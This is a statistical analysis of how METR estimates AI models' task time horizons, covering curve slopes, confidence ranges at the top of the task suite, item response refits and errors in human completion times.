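The explanation is the usual trade-off between bias and noise. A shared slope is slightly wrong for any model whose true slope differs from the average. Fitting a separate slope for each model removes this bias, but each slope must then be estimated from a single model's results, and the error in that estimate can be larger than the difference between the model's true slope and the average.

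Fisher information gives a rough estimate of the slope's standard error. The estimates here assume 80 independent tasks, about as many as METR has task families, spaced evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, the standard error is about 0.2. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, it is about 0.3, because few tasks are longer than its horizon.

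By comparison, Hilton's slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, a spread of 0.42. If all 14 models had the same true slope and independent errors of 0.2, we would expect a wider spread of about 0.7. The errors aren't independent, since the models took the same tasks, so this doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal. The slope of 0.6 for Opus 4.6 looks unusually shallow, but it is within one standard error of the average.

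Errors in the slope cause errors in the horizon. For the model with the 12-hour horizon, the 95% range extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction if the fit has to estimate the slope, and by 2.6 if the slope is known. Sharing one slope across all the models comes close to the second case because all their results help to estimate it. One model's failures on short tasks then change the slope of its curve much less, so their effect is roughly that shown in the last column of the invented example.

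One drawback of a shared slope is that every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth at the slope implied by the Opus 4.6 estimates. The 80% horizons therefore add nothing to a comparison between models. If a lab made its model more reliable on short tasks but no better at long ones, both estimated horizons would still rise together. Another drawback is that adding a new model can slightly change the estimates for old ones.

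The tests on held-out data also can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than any in the suite, because they only measure how well each curve predicts results on tasks like those already there, averaged over many AI models. Still, for the range they cover, two separate analyses favor the shared slope, and it deals with the most troubling behavior of METR's fit, so it seems the better default.

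### Does the curve create the trend?

The choice of curve can move one horizon by a third, and *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that the exponential growth in horizons over time also follows "almost tautologically" from assuming a logistic curve. The post's analysis used only the models' overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, not which tasks each model had passed. It assumed a slope of 0.7 for every model and recovered the same straight line on a log scale.

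The last point is true but a weak objection. Any logistic fit with a fixed slope depends only on the weighted number of successes, as the Rasch model does, and the shared-slope fit that predicts best has nearly the same property.

The post is more convincing about individual estimates. METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model passed around 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. There were only six tasks between two and four hours, and the model failed them all, which pulled the fitted curve below its actual success rate on the shorter tasks. So tasks much longer than the horizon can also distort an estimate.

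A METR employee, speaking personally, replied under the post that many other curves also produce the exponential trend. He fitted a deliberately unrealistic straight line to each model's success rates and still got exponential growth. He thinks the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and the models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate.

The arithmetic supports him. On the evenly spaced suite above, passing another 5% of the tasks multiplies the horizon by about 1.8 for nearly any curve symmetric around its 50% point, as long as the curve keeps its shape and most of its decline lies within the suite. Steady gains in the score therefore produce exponential gains in the horizon. The trend does not come from the choice of a logistic curve, but it does depend on measuring difficulty by the logarithm of human time.

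Later reanalyses found similar doubling times. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian item response fit from February 2026, gives each task its own slope and calls METR's use of one slope per model non-standard. Its doubling time is about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times instead of the curve, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% while individual horizons moved much more.

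Another commenter on the December post dropped the curve. For each possible task length, he used a local regression to estimate the success rate from tasks of similar length, and he kept the lengths at which he couldn't rule out a rate of 50%. The overall trend was similar, but the intervals for individual models were generally somewhat wider.

A logistic fit gets part of its precision from distant tasks, so an estimate that uses only nearby tasks is less precise. If an evaluator tests the model with the 12-hour horizon on the evenly spaced suite, but uses only tasks within a factor of two of 12 hours, about ten tasks remain. The 95% range for the horizon then extends by a factor of about 4.3 in each direction, compared with 3.2 for the logistic fit to all 80 tasks. A local method can also fail when a model does too well. When Barry added simulated noise to the human times, the LOESS curve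 for Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50%, so the model had no 50% horizon.

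## When a model outgrows the hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, which is near the top of a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours. As AI models improve, the suite runs out of tasks that they usually fail, and then of tasks that they fail half the time. This makes the strongest models' horizons increasingly hard to estimate precisely.

### A toy suite that ends at 16 hours

A toy suite shows how quickly the precision goes. It has ten independent tasks at each of seven lengths, from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and the slope is 0.6 log-odds per doubling, METR's average. Three imaginary AI models with true horizons of 2, 16 and 64 hours attempt each task once. On average, they pass this many of the ten tasks at each length:

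| Task length | 2-hour model | 16-hour model | 64-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 30 minutes | 7.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 hour | 6.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 hours | 5.0 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 4 hours | 3.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 8 hours | 2.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 16 hours | 1.4 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

The 2-hour model fails 35 of the 70 tasks, the 16-hour model about 14, and the 64-hour model only five or six. The approximate 95% range for each horizon extends by these factors in each direction:

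| True horizon | Slope known | Slope fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 hours | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 64 hours | 2.8 | 13 |

If we know the slope, we lose surprisingly little precision when a model outgrows the suite. The 64-hour model's horizon is four times as long as the longest task, but we can still estimate it to be between about 23 and 180 hours. If the fit also has to estimate the slope, the range runs from 5 hours to more than 800, which is too wide to be useful.

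### Where the factor of 13 comes from

With two unknowns, Fisher information becomes a two-by-two matrix. Let w be p × (1 − p) for a task, b the slope per doubling, and d the number of doublings by which the model's horizon exceeds the task's length (negative for tasks longer than the horizon). The matrix has three different entries, each a sum over all 70 tasks:

A = b² × sum of w

B = b × sum of (d × w)

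C = sum of (d² × w)

| | Horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | A | B |
| Slope | B | C |

A is the information about the horizon when the slope is known, and C is the information about the slope when the horizon is known. B reflects how far a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Inverting the matrix gives the information about the horizon that remains when the slope is unknown:

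A − B²/C

For the three models, the numbers are:

| | 2-hour model | 16-hour model | 64-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.70 | 3.33 | 1.69 |
| B | 0 | 9.82 | 9.44 |
| C | 40.7 | 53.2 | 63.2 |
| A − B²/C | 4.70 | 1.52 | 0.28 |

For the 64-hour model, the standard error is 1/√0.28, or 1.89 doublings. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.7 doublings, and 2^3.7 is 13.

B is zero for the 2-hour model because the tasks lie evenly on both sides of its horizon. Flattening its curve lowers the predicted success rates on short tasks and raises them on long ones, which no change of horizon can do. For the 64-hour model, every task is shorter than the horizon. Flattening the curve lowers all the predictions and lengthening the horizon raises them all, so the two changes together can leave the predictions nearly the same. Not knowing the slope therefore removes 83% of the information about this model's horizon,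 and an evaluator would need six times as many tasks of the same lengths to make up for it.

### Why the upper end is so far away

The factors above are the same in both directions because the matrix describes only how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak. Farther out, the likelihood drops off quickly toward short horizons and slowly toward long ones. Compare the 16-hour model's true curve with a flatter one that has a horizon of 128 hours:

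| Task length | Horizon 16 hours, slope 0.6 | Horizon 128 hours, slope 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours (not in the suite) | 23% | 57% |

The horizons differ by a factor of eight, but the predictions for tasks shorter than 16 hours never differ by more than 11 percentage points. If the model's results match its true curve exactly, they are only about five times as probable under that curve as under the flatter one.

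A better 95% range keeps every horizon under which the results are at least about a seventh as probable as under the best fit, using the best slope for each horizon. For results that match the true curves, it gives:

| True horizon | 95% range, slope fitted |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 to 4 hours |
| 16 hours | 7 to about 180 hours |
| 64 hours | 17 hours to over a thousand years |

The thousand-year figure is an artifact of results that can barely rule out a flat curve, on which the model would pass 92% of tasks of any length and never drop to 50%.

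Short horizons are easy to rule out because the model passes many tasks that it would mostly fail if its horizon were short. Ruling out long horizons requires failures, and the 64-hour model has only five or six, so the upper end of its range depends mostly on the assumed curve. With no failures, the estimate would be infinite, as it was for model D. If we know the slope, the 16-hour model's range is 8 to 35 hours, roughly a factor of two on each side, so most of the lopsidedness comes from having to fit the slope.

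METR's bootstrap produces lopsided ranges in a different way. When it resamples the 79 task families, some draws leave out the ones that a strong model fails. Suppose all of a model's failures on long tasks come from three families. About 4.7% of draws contain none of the three, and in those draws little except the shape of the curve limits the horizon estimate. Since only 2.5% of draws fall above the 95% range, these draws are enough to set its upper end.

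### The ranges for real models

METR's estimates show the same pattern. All of these are from TH1.1:

| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% range | Factor down | Factor up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
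| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

(The first four rows are METR's January 2026 figures, from before it corrected the regularization mistake. The last row, which Cotra gives, is from March, after the correction.)

The factor down hardly changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, while the factor up triples. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally and that capability levels in this range are really hard to tell apart.

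The first published range for Opus 4.5 was even more lopsided. In December 2025, METR estimated its horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. TH1.1 has 31, and the upper end for the same model fell to about 12 hours. In METR's January note, a co-author on the Kwa and colleagues paper said that METR intends the error bars to be taken seriously, and that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

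Even the 31 tasks are bunched toward the lower end. The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or longer. If a model had a 50% chance on each of those five and we knew the slope, we could estimate its horizon from them only to within a factor of about 7.5 in each direction. Nearly all the precision in such a model's estimate must come from shorter tasks and the curve that connects them.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, then TH1.1. According to The Decoder, METR put the model at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and METR doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that the model was also the last point on METR's original plot. METR has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's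 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Estimates below the 16-hour limit can still be imprecise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is four hours under the limit, but the top of its range is more than 12 times the bottom.

In June, METR (2026) again ran out of hard enough tasks while testing Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish the bound. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test results alone were not enough to support that judgment, so METR also used the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

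Losing precision at the upper end of the range is awkward because someone deciding whether a model is safe to release usually wants to know what it can't do.

### How much a few tasks can change

The matrix also shows how much a single result matters. If one of the three imaginary models passes one more 16-hour task than expected, its estimated horizon rises by roughly this much:

| True horizon | Slope known | Slope fitted |
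|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 13% | 31% |
| 64 hours | 28% | 110% |

One lucky success would thus double the estimate for the 64-hour model.

METR's data contain a real example, which Barry found when he checked whether the public tasks affect the results. About 15% of TH1.1 is public: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. A developer could in principle have trained a model on these. Without them, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

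To find out why, Barry compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. There were only six. Neither model ever passed one of them, and on one HCAST task the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. The other four were RE-Bench tasks:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
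| A small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth RE-Bench task every time. All five RE-Bench tasks count as eight-hour tasks, so they make up a sixth of the long tasks in the suite.

Cheating seems an unlikely explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench ones. RE-Bench tasks reward optimization, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization tasks in general. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

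The estimate depends on whether the suite includes five optimization tasks or none, and no rule sets how many it should include. So I don't think 7 hours 11 minutes is a corrected version of 11 hours 59 minutes. Both estimates are well inside the published range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Estimates for models with shorter horizons can also change between task suites. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes on the original suite to 214 minutes on TH1.1. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance.

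### The case against reading too much into the plot

*How to game the METR plot* raised the problem of having too few long tasks before Opus 4.6 existed. During 2025 the best models' horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The post objects to people basing research priorities, predictions about AI and possibly investments on so few tasks.

It also argues that a developer could deliberately lengthen its models' horizons. The published description of HCAST lists each task's topic, and many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A company could buy or generate training data on those subjects. It could also do this without METR in mind, since OpenAI, for example, openly aims its Codex models at such skills.

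The post also offers an explanation for the poor fit to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed all six tasks between two and four hours long. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had been wary of training its models on skills that attackers could use. If so, the model's horizon partly reflected that caution. This is a guess, and the misfit is itself uncertain, since the model's 60% success rate on slightly shorter tasks could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

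A commenter on the post adds that Opus 4.5 had roughly twice GPT-5's horizon, even though it scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 scored about 70%. On a suite of 170 tasks, five percentage points is eight or nine tasks. Another commenter looked at success rates within each band of task lengths instead of using the fitted curve. By eye, Opus 4.5 seemed one or two months ahead of the trend, compared with four and a half months by its horizon.

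METR staff accepted much of this. A researcher who co-wrote the original time horizon paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his own list of problems. In the January note that followed, METR says the suite's size was fine at first but had become a problem because there were too few tasks longer than two hours for testing future models. The suite was small because METR preferred quality to quantity, and because building tasks and paying people to attempt them was very expensive.

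The note concedes that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade. To be sure it isn't overestimating real-world performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, and these are hard to make. Barry's check suggests that models haven't memorized the public tasks, but it doesn't settle this question, because a model trained on cybersecurity contests in general would do better on the private tasks too.

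The post also suggested that the link between task length and success might come mostly from the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds. A commenter reran the analysis without them, and the slope hardly changed, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length instead of 7.2. Task length explained less of the variation, 51% instead of 83%, but we should expect that when the lengths cover a narrower range. One reply pointed out that length would explain none of the variation if every task took 47 minutes.

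METR's strongest answer is that the paper was mainly about the trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly affects the long-run doubling time. I find this convincing for the period from 2019 to 2025 as a whole. It helps less in judging whether progress sped up in the last six months, because that depends on the two or three newest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

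### What we can still learn from the strongest models

We can still put a lower bound on the model's time horizon. The TH1.1 data included 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A model with a one-hour horizon would be very unlikely to do that, whatever curve we fit. The bottom of Opus 4.6's range, 5.3 hours, is therefore much better supported than the top, though it still depends on the tasks' estimated lengths, which are probably too high for the longest tasks.

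Forecasters can use such a bound. Cotra argued from the 14 tasks that if progress continued at the recent pace for ten more months, AI agents would probably no longer fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her argument doesn't depend on knowing Opus 4.6's precise horizon.

Comparisons between models that took the same tasks also hold up better than the separate ranges suggest. Suppose one model passes 55 of 70 independent tasks and another passes 47. If they had taken different tests of equal difficulty, two equally good models would differ by this much or more about 13% of the time. But suppose they took the same test, and the results were:

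| | Model 2 passes | Model 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 passes | 45 | 10 |
| Model 1 fails | 2 | 13 |

The 58 tasks on which the two models agree, including any unusually easy ones that both pass, don't help tell them apart. Of the other 12, model 1 passes 10 and model 2 passes 2. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

The gain is smaller for METR's horizons. METR says the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than for single models, and that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The models' horizon estimates share only some of their errors. A wrong human completion time for a task affects all of them, but the five RE-Bench tasks raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 far more than any other model's.

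Paired comparisons also stop working once models pass nearly everything. If the weaker of two models fails only five tasks, the stronger one can win on at most five. Even a 5–0 result would happen about 6% of the time between equally good models.

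## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's horizons assume that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Individual tasks clearly depart from this, as the mix of easy and impossible tasks near GPT-5's horizon showed. An error in the assumed average relationship would matter more, because it would distort the horizons of all models in the affected range.

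To check this, we can ignore the human times at first, estimate each task's difficulty from the AI results, and then compare the two.

### Fit, regress, read off

Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring and divide it into three steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the table of results. This gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty.
2. Regress the difficulties on the human times. This gives a curve for the average difficulty of tasks of each length.
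3. For each AI model, find the length at which the curve equals the model's ability. That length is its 50% horizon.

Suppose step 1 gives these difficulties for five invented tasks, and step 2 fits a straight line to them:

| Human time | Difficulty from AI results | Difficulty on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 4 minutes | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 16 minutes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 64 minutes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
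| 256 minutes | 2.4 | 2.2 |

An AI model's ability of 1.5 falls between the difficulties of the last two tasks. The line reaches 1.5 at about 104 minutes, so that is the model's horizon. The 16-minute task was easier than its length suggests. Its difficulty is what the line predicts for a task of about 9 minutes.

METR's method does the first two steps at once and assumes that the curve is a straight line in log time. The general method doesn't need that assumption or human time. The Lexile Framework, which schools use to match readers with books, similarly ties a reading-ability scale to an outside measure.

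### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian applied the idea to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models with two fits of their own. The first replaces METR's straight line with a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log human time)

The curve f is a monotone spline that never falls as tasks get longer. All the AI models share this curve and the same slope. If f were a straight line, the fit would reduce to the shared-slope logistic regression that predicted best in METR's comparison.

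Their second fit also gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + the task's own deviation

Statisticians call this an explanatory item response model, because known features of a task explain part of its difficulty. The AI results determine the rest. A task's estimated difficulty stays close to the value predicted from its human time and family if only a few runs are informative about it, but can move far from that value if many are. The family effect also replaces METR's rule of thumb for giving less weight to large families. Following the three steps literally, with a Rasch fit and then a spline, worked almost as well as either of these fits.

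In the fitted curve, difficulty rises almost in a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI models than a typical two-minute one.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible fits scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of the held-out measures described earlier. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where a straight line has to cut through the flat stretch. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's published 95% ranges. For most individual models, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26.

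The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the splines improve our understanding of GPT-4-era models but add little for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a tenfold jump means

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks exactly as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the first is much easier. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that each doubling of length adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and only 0.2 inside it, and that the slope is 0.6 per unit:

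| Jump in the horizon | Ability gained | Chance on the longer tasks before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.7 units | 40% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 units | 12% |

A model with a 3-minute horizon in this example already solves 40% of half-hour tasks, so a small improvement in ability multiplies its horizon by ten. If ability rises at a steady pace, the first jump takes a fifth as long as the second. An error of 0.3 units in ability changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.2 where the curve is steep and about 2.8 where it is flat.

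Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two requirements: human time should predict AI success, and equal increases in human time should mean equal increases in difficulty. METR's suite does well on the first overall, but poorly within the flat stretch. An increase in human time across that stretch can't mean the same increase in difficulty as it does elsewhere, so the suite fails the second requirement.

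For other kinds of work, human time may not predict AI success well. METR found only a weak correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and they suggest that another measure may work better for robotics.

We also can't assume that the nearly straight part of the curve continues beyond 30 hours, where METR's data end. New tasks that take people weeks could be barely harder for AI than tasks that take days, or far harder. Fitting a straight line wouldn't show which, because it assumes the trend continues unchanged.

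### METR's horizons are nearly ability scores

The second fit also gives each AI model an ability, which Nguyen and Fithian call its Rasch ability. They stretched and shifted these abilities to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were visibly closer to the rescaled abilities than to the second fit's own horizons.

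In a shared-slope logistic fit, the log of the horizon is the model's ability in different units. That ability depends on results across the whole suite, from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours. The flat stretch covers only a small part of this range, so fitting a straight line through it barely changes the ability estimates. It distorts the conversion from ability to minutes, but only for models whose horizons lie in or near the flat stretch.

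METR's chart shows ability on these tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The flat stretch matters little for comparing two models or measuring how fast ability is rising, but it does matter for estimating what length of task GPT-4 could do half the time.

The match would have been worse if the curve had bent more, and it could get worse as evaluators add longer tasks.

### BRIDGE and tasks that nobody timed

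If difficulty tracks human time closely enough, we can also run the conversion in reverse and use AI models' results on a task to estimate how long people would need for it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) aim to do this in *BRIDGE*. Timing skilled people is slow and expensive, while results from AI models are often already public.

They fitted a 2PL to results from five collections of tasks:

| Collection | Tasks | Human times available |
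|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | 170 software tasks | Yes, used to set the scale |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real GitHub issues | Four broad time brackets |
| Cybench | Security contest challenges | Time until the first solution in the contest |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine-learning competitions | None |
| GDPval | Work tasks from 44 occupations | None |

Each MLE-bench competition counted as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry, and winning a medal. About half of the model-task pairs had results.

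On METR's tasks, the fitted difficulties explained 81% of the variation in the log of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that difficulty should rise linearly with the log of human time, but their argument relies on METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially, so the fit to METR's tasks is better evidence.

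BRIDGE then tested the conversion on tasks whose human times it hadn't used. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time. On SWE-bench Verified, the median estimate rose with each longer time bracket. BRIDGE's estimates were also better than those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were asked to guess the times from the task descriptions. Both models overestimated the times on Cybench, and their guesses on SWE-bench Verified were too close together to separate the longer brackets well.

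On Cybench, the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in actual times. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out the challenges that no AI model had solved, because estimates of their difficulty would have been unreliable. The method therefore works worst on the hardest tasks, where human times are also most expensive to collect.

The collections also have few AI models in common. Only six models in the study have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and none is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model has results on both METR's tasks and GDPval or MLE-bench, so the times for those two depend on links through other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues deleted results at random to see whether gaps in the table matter. With half the results gone, the rank correlation between the old and new difficulties was still 0.97. The order of the difficulties is therefore stable when results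 are missing at random, but this doesn't test what happens when only a few models connect the benchmarks.

Even so, the resulting trend is close to METR's. The best models' 50% horizon doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by late 2025. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes. The study needed no new human times, but its scale comes from METR's human times, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

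The two-hour figure is lower than METR's TH1.1 estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the model BRIDGE ranks first. The different tasks probably explain part of the gap, and the direction of the regression may explain another part. Nguyen and Fithian predict difficulty from human time, while Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, which is the right direction for estimating how long an untimed task would take people. When difficulty and human time are imperfectly correlated, the two regressions give different lines, and the second pulls long horizons toward the average task length. With an R² of 0.81, a model's distance from that average on the log scale shrinks to 81% of what the first line would give. If the average task took 5 minutes, a horizon of 5 hours would shrink to about 2 hours 20 minutes.

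### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's refit, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates task difficulty, model ability and the growth of ability over time in one Bayesian fit. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests.

He tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. A straight line for ability means exponential growth in horizons, because horizons are on a log scale. All four fitted the data through GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about equally well. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years are very different:

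| Growth of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

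(Moss takes 125 years from the AI Futures Project, as a possible threshold for a fully automated coder.)

Each interval is calculated as if its own growth curve were correct, so none expresses the full uncertainty. The straight line gives an interval of about 28 months for the date of the 125-year horizon, but switching to the quadratic moves the central date by two and a half years. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

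Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the other curves would probably fit the longer record less well. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and found that they still fit about equally well. However, with the older models included, the trend has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits easily. A better measure of difficulty wouldn't settle which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly in their predictions for future models.

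### A typical task or a random one

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. By his estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because difficulty varies so much among tasks of the same length, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

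An invented model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours shows the difference. At every length, a third of the tasks are average for their length, a third are as easy as average tasks one fifth as long, and a third are as hard as average tasks five times as long. On any one kind of task, the model's slope is 1.5 per natural-log unit:

| Human time | Easy third | Average third | Hard third | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
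| 24 minutes | 99% | 92% | 50% | 80% |
| 48 minutes | 98% | 80% | 26% | 68% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 50% | 8% | 50% |

The typical 80% horizon is 48 minutes, and the marginal one is 24 minutes. At shorter lengths, easy tasks can't raise the overall success rate much because the model already passes nearly all of them, while hard tasks still lower it. At 2 hours the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon. Someone who gives the model a mixed batch of tasks needs the marginal horizon.

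Moss thought that METR reported something close to the typical horizon. Kwa replied that METR's figures are closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to all runs on tasks of each length, both easy and hard. The invented model supports Kwa's reply. METR's method would use only the last column, and a logistic curve through that column's 80% and 50% points has a slope of 0.86, which is much flatter than 1.5 and very close to METR's actual average of 0.87. METR's slope already includes the variation between tasks, even though the formula has no separate term for it.

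Moss accepted that he had described METR's method wrongly, but he wasn't convinced that it gives the marginal horizon either, since the fit never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty. His own 80% horizons lie on both sides of METR's:

| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newest model in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical task | 21 minutes | About 110 minutes |
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
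| Moss, random task | 0.8 minutes | 5 to 6 minutes |

The figures in the bottom row look too low. Suppose a model always solved tasks up to some difficulty and never solved harder ones. With a spread of 4.7, its marginal 80% horizon would be about 27% of its 50% horizon, or 16 minutes for a model with a one-hour horizon like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Something else must lower the figure to 0.8 minutes, perhaps the shallow slopes that Moss's fit gives to some tasks. Kwa said he wasn't sure why the numbers were so low, and Moss found 6 minutes rather short compared with his experience using the models.

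Later work also supports METR on this. The second fit by Nguyen and Fithian explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty, and for the strongest models its success curves nearly match the ordinary logistic ones. If METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long, the curves should be far apart.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian fit, also using the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that part of the variation Moss found between tasks was error in the human times. For example, if METR's staff estimate 2 hours for a task that takes a person 8 hours, the task will look unexpectedly hard for its length.

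### How wrong the human times are

Barry's March 2026 note for METR also measured these errors. For timed attempts, he compared different people's times on the same task. For estimates, he used tasks where METR had first estimated a time and people had later completed the task. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts helps:

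| Source of the human time | Factor that contains 80% of the errors |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 |
| Estimate by METR staff | 3.8 |

(The table uses the unrounded spreads in Barry's note.) The factor for estimates may be too optimistic for the hardest tasks, because Barry could check an estimate only if somebody later finished the task, and METR relies on estimates most for tasks nobody finished.

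These errors don't simply average out at the top of the scale. Imagine a suite with 12 tasks that truly take 4 hours, 12 that take 8 hours and 12 that take 16 hours, and none that take longer. Each recorded time is equally likely to be half the true time, exactly right, or double:

| Recorded time | Truly 4 hours | Truly 8 hours | Truly 16 hours | Geometric mean of true times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
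| 8 hours | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 8 hours |
| 16 hours | None | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 11.3 hours |
| 32 hours | None | None | 4 tasks | 16 hours |

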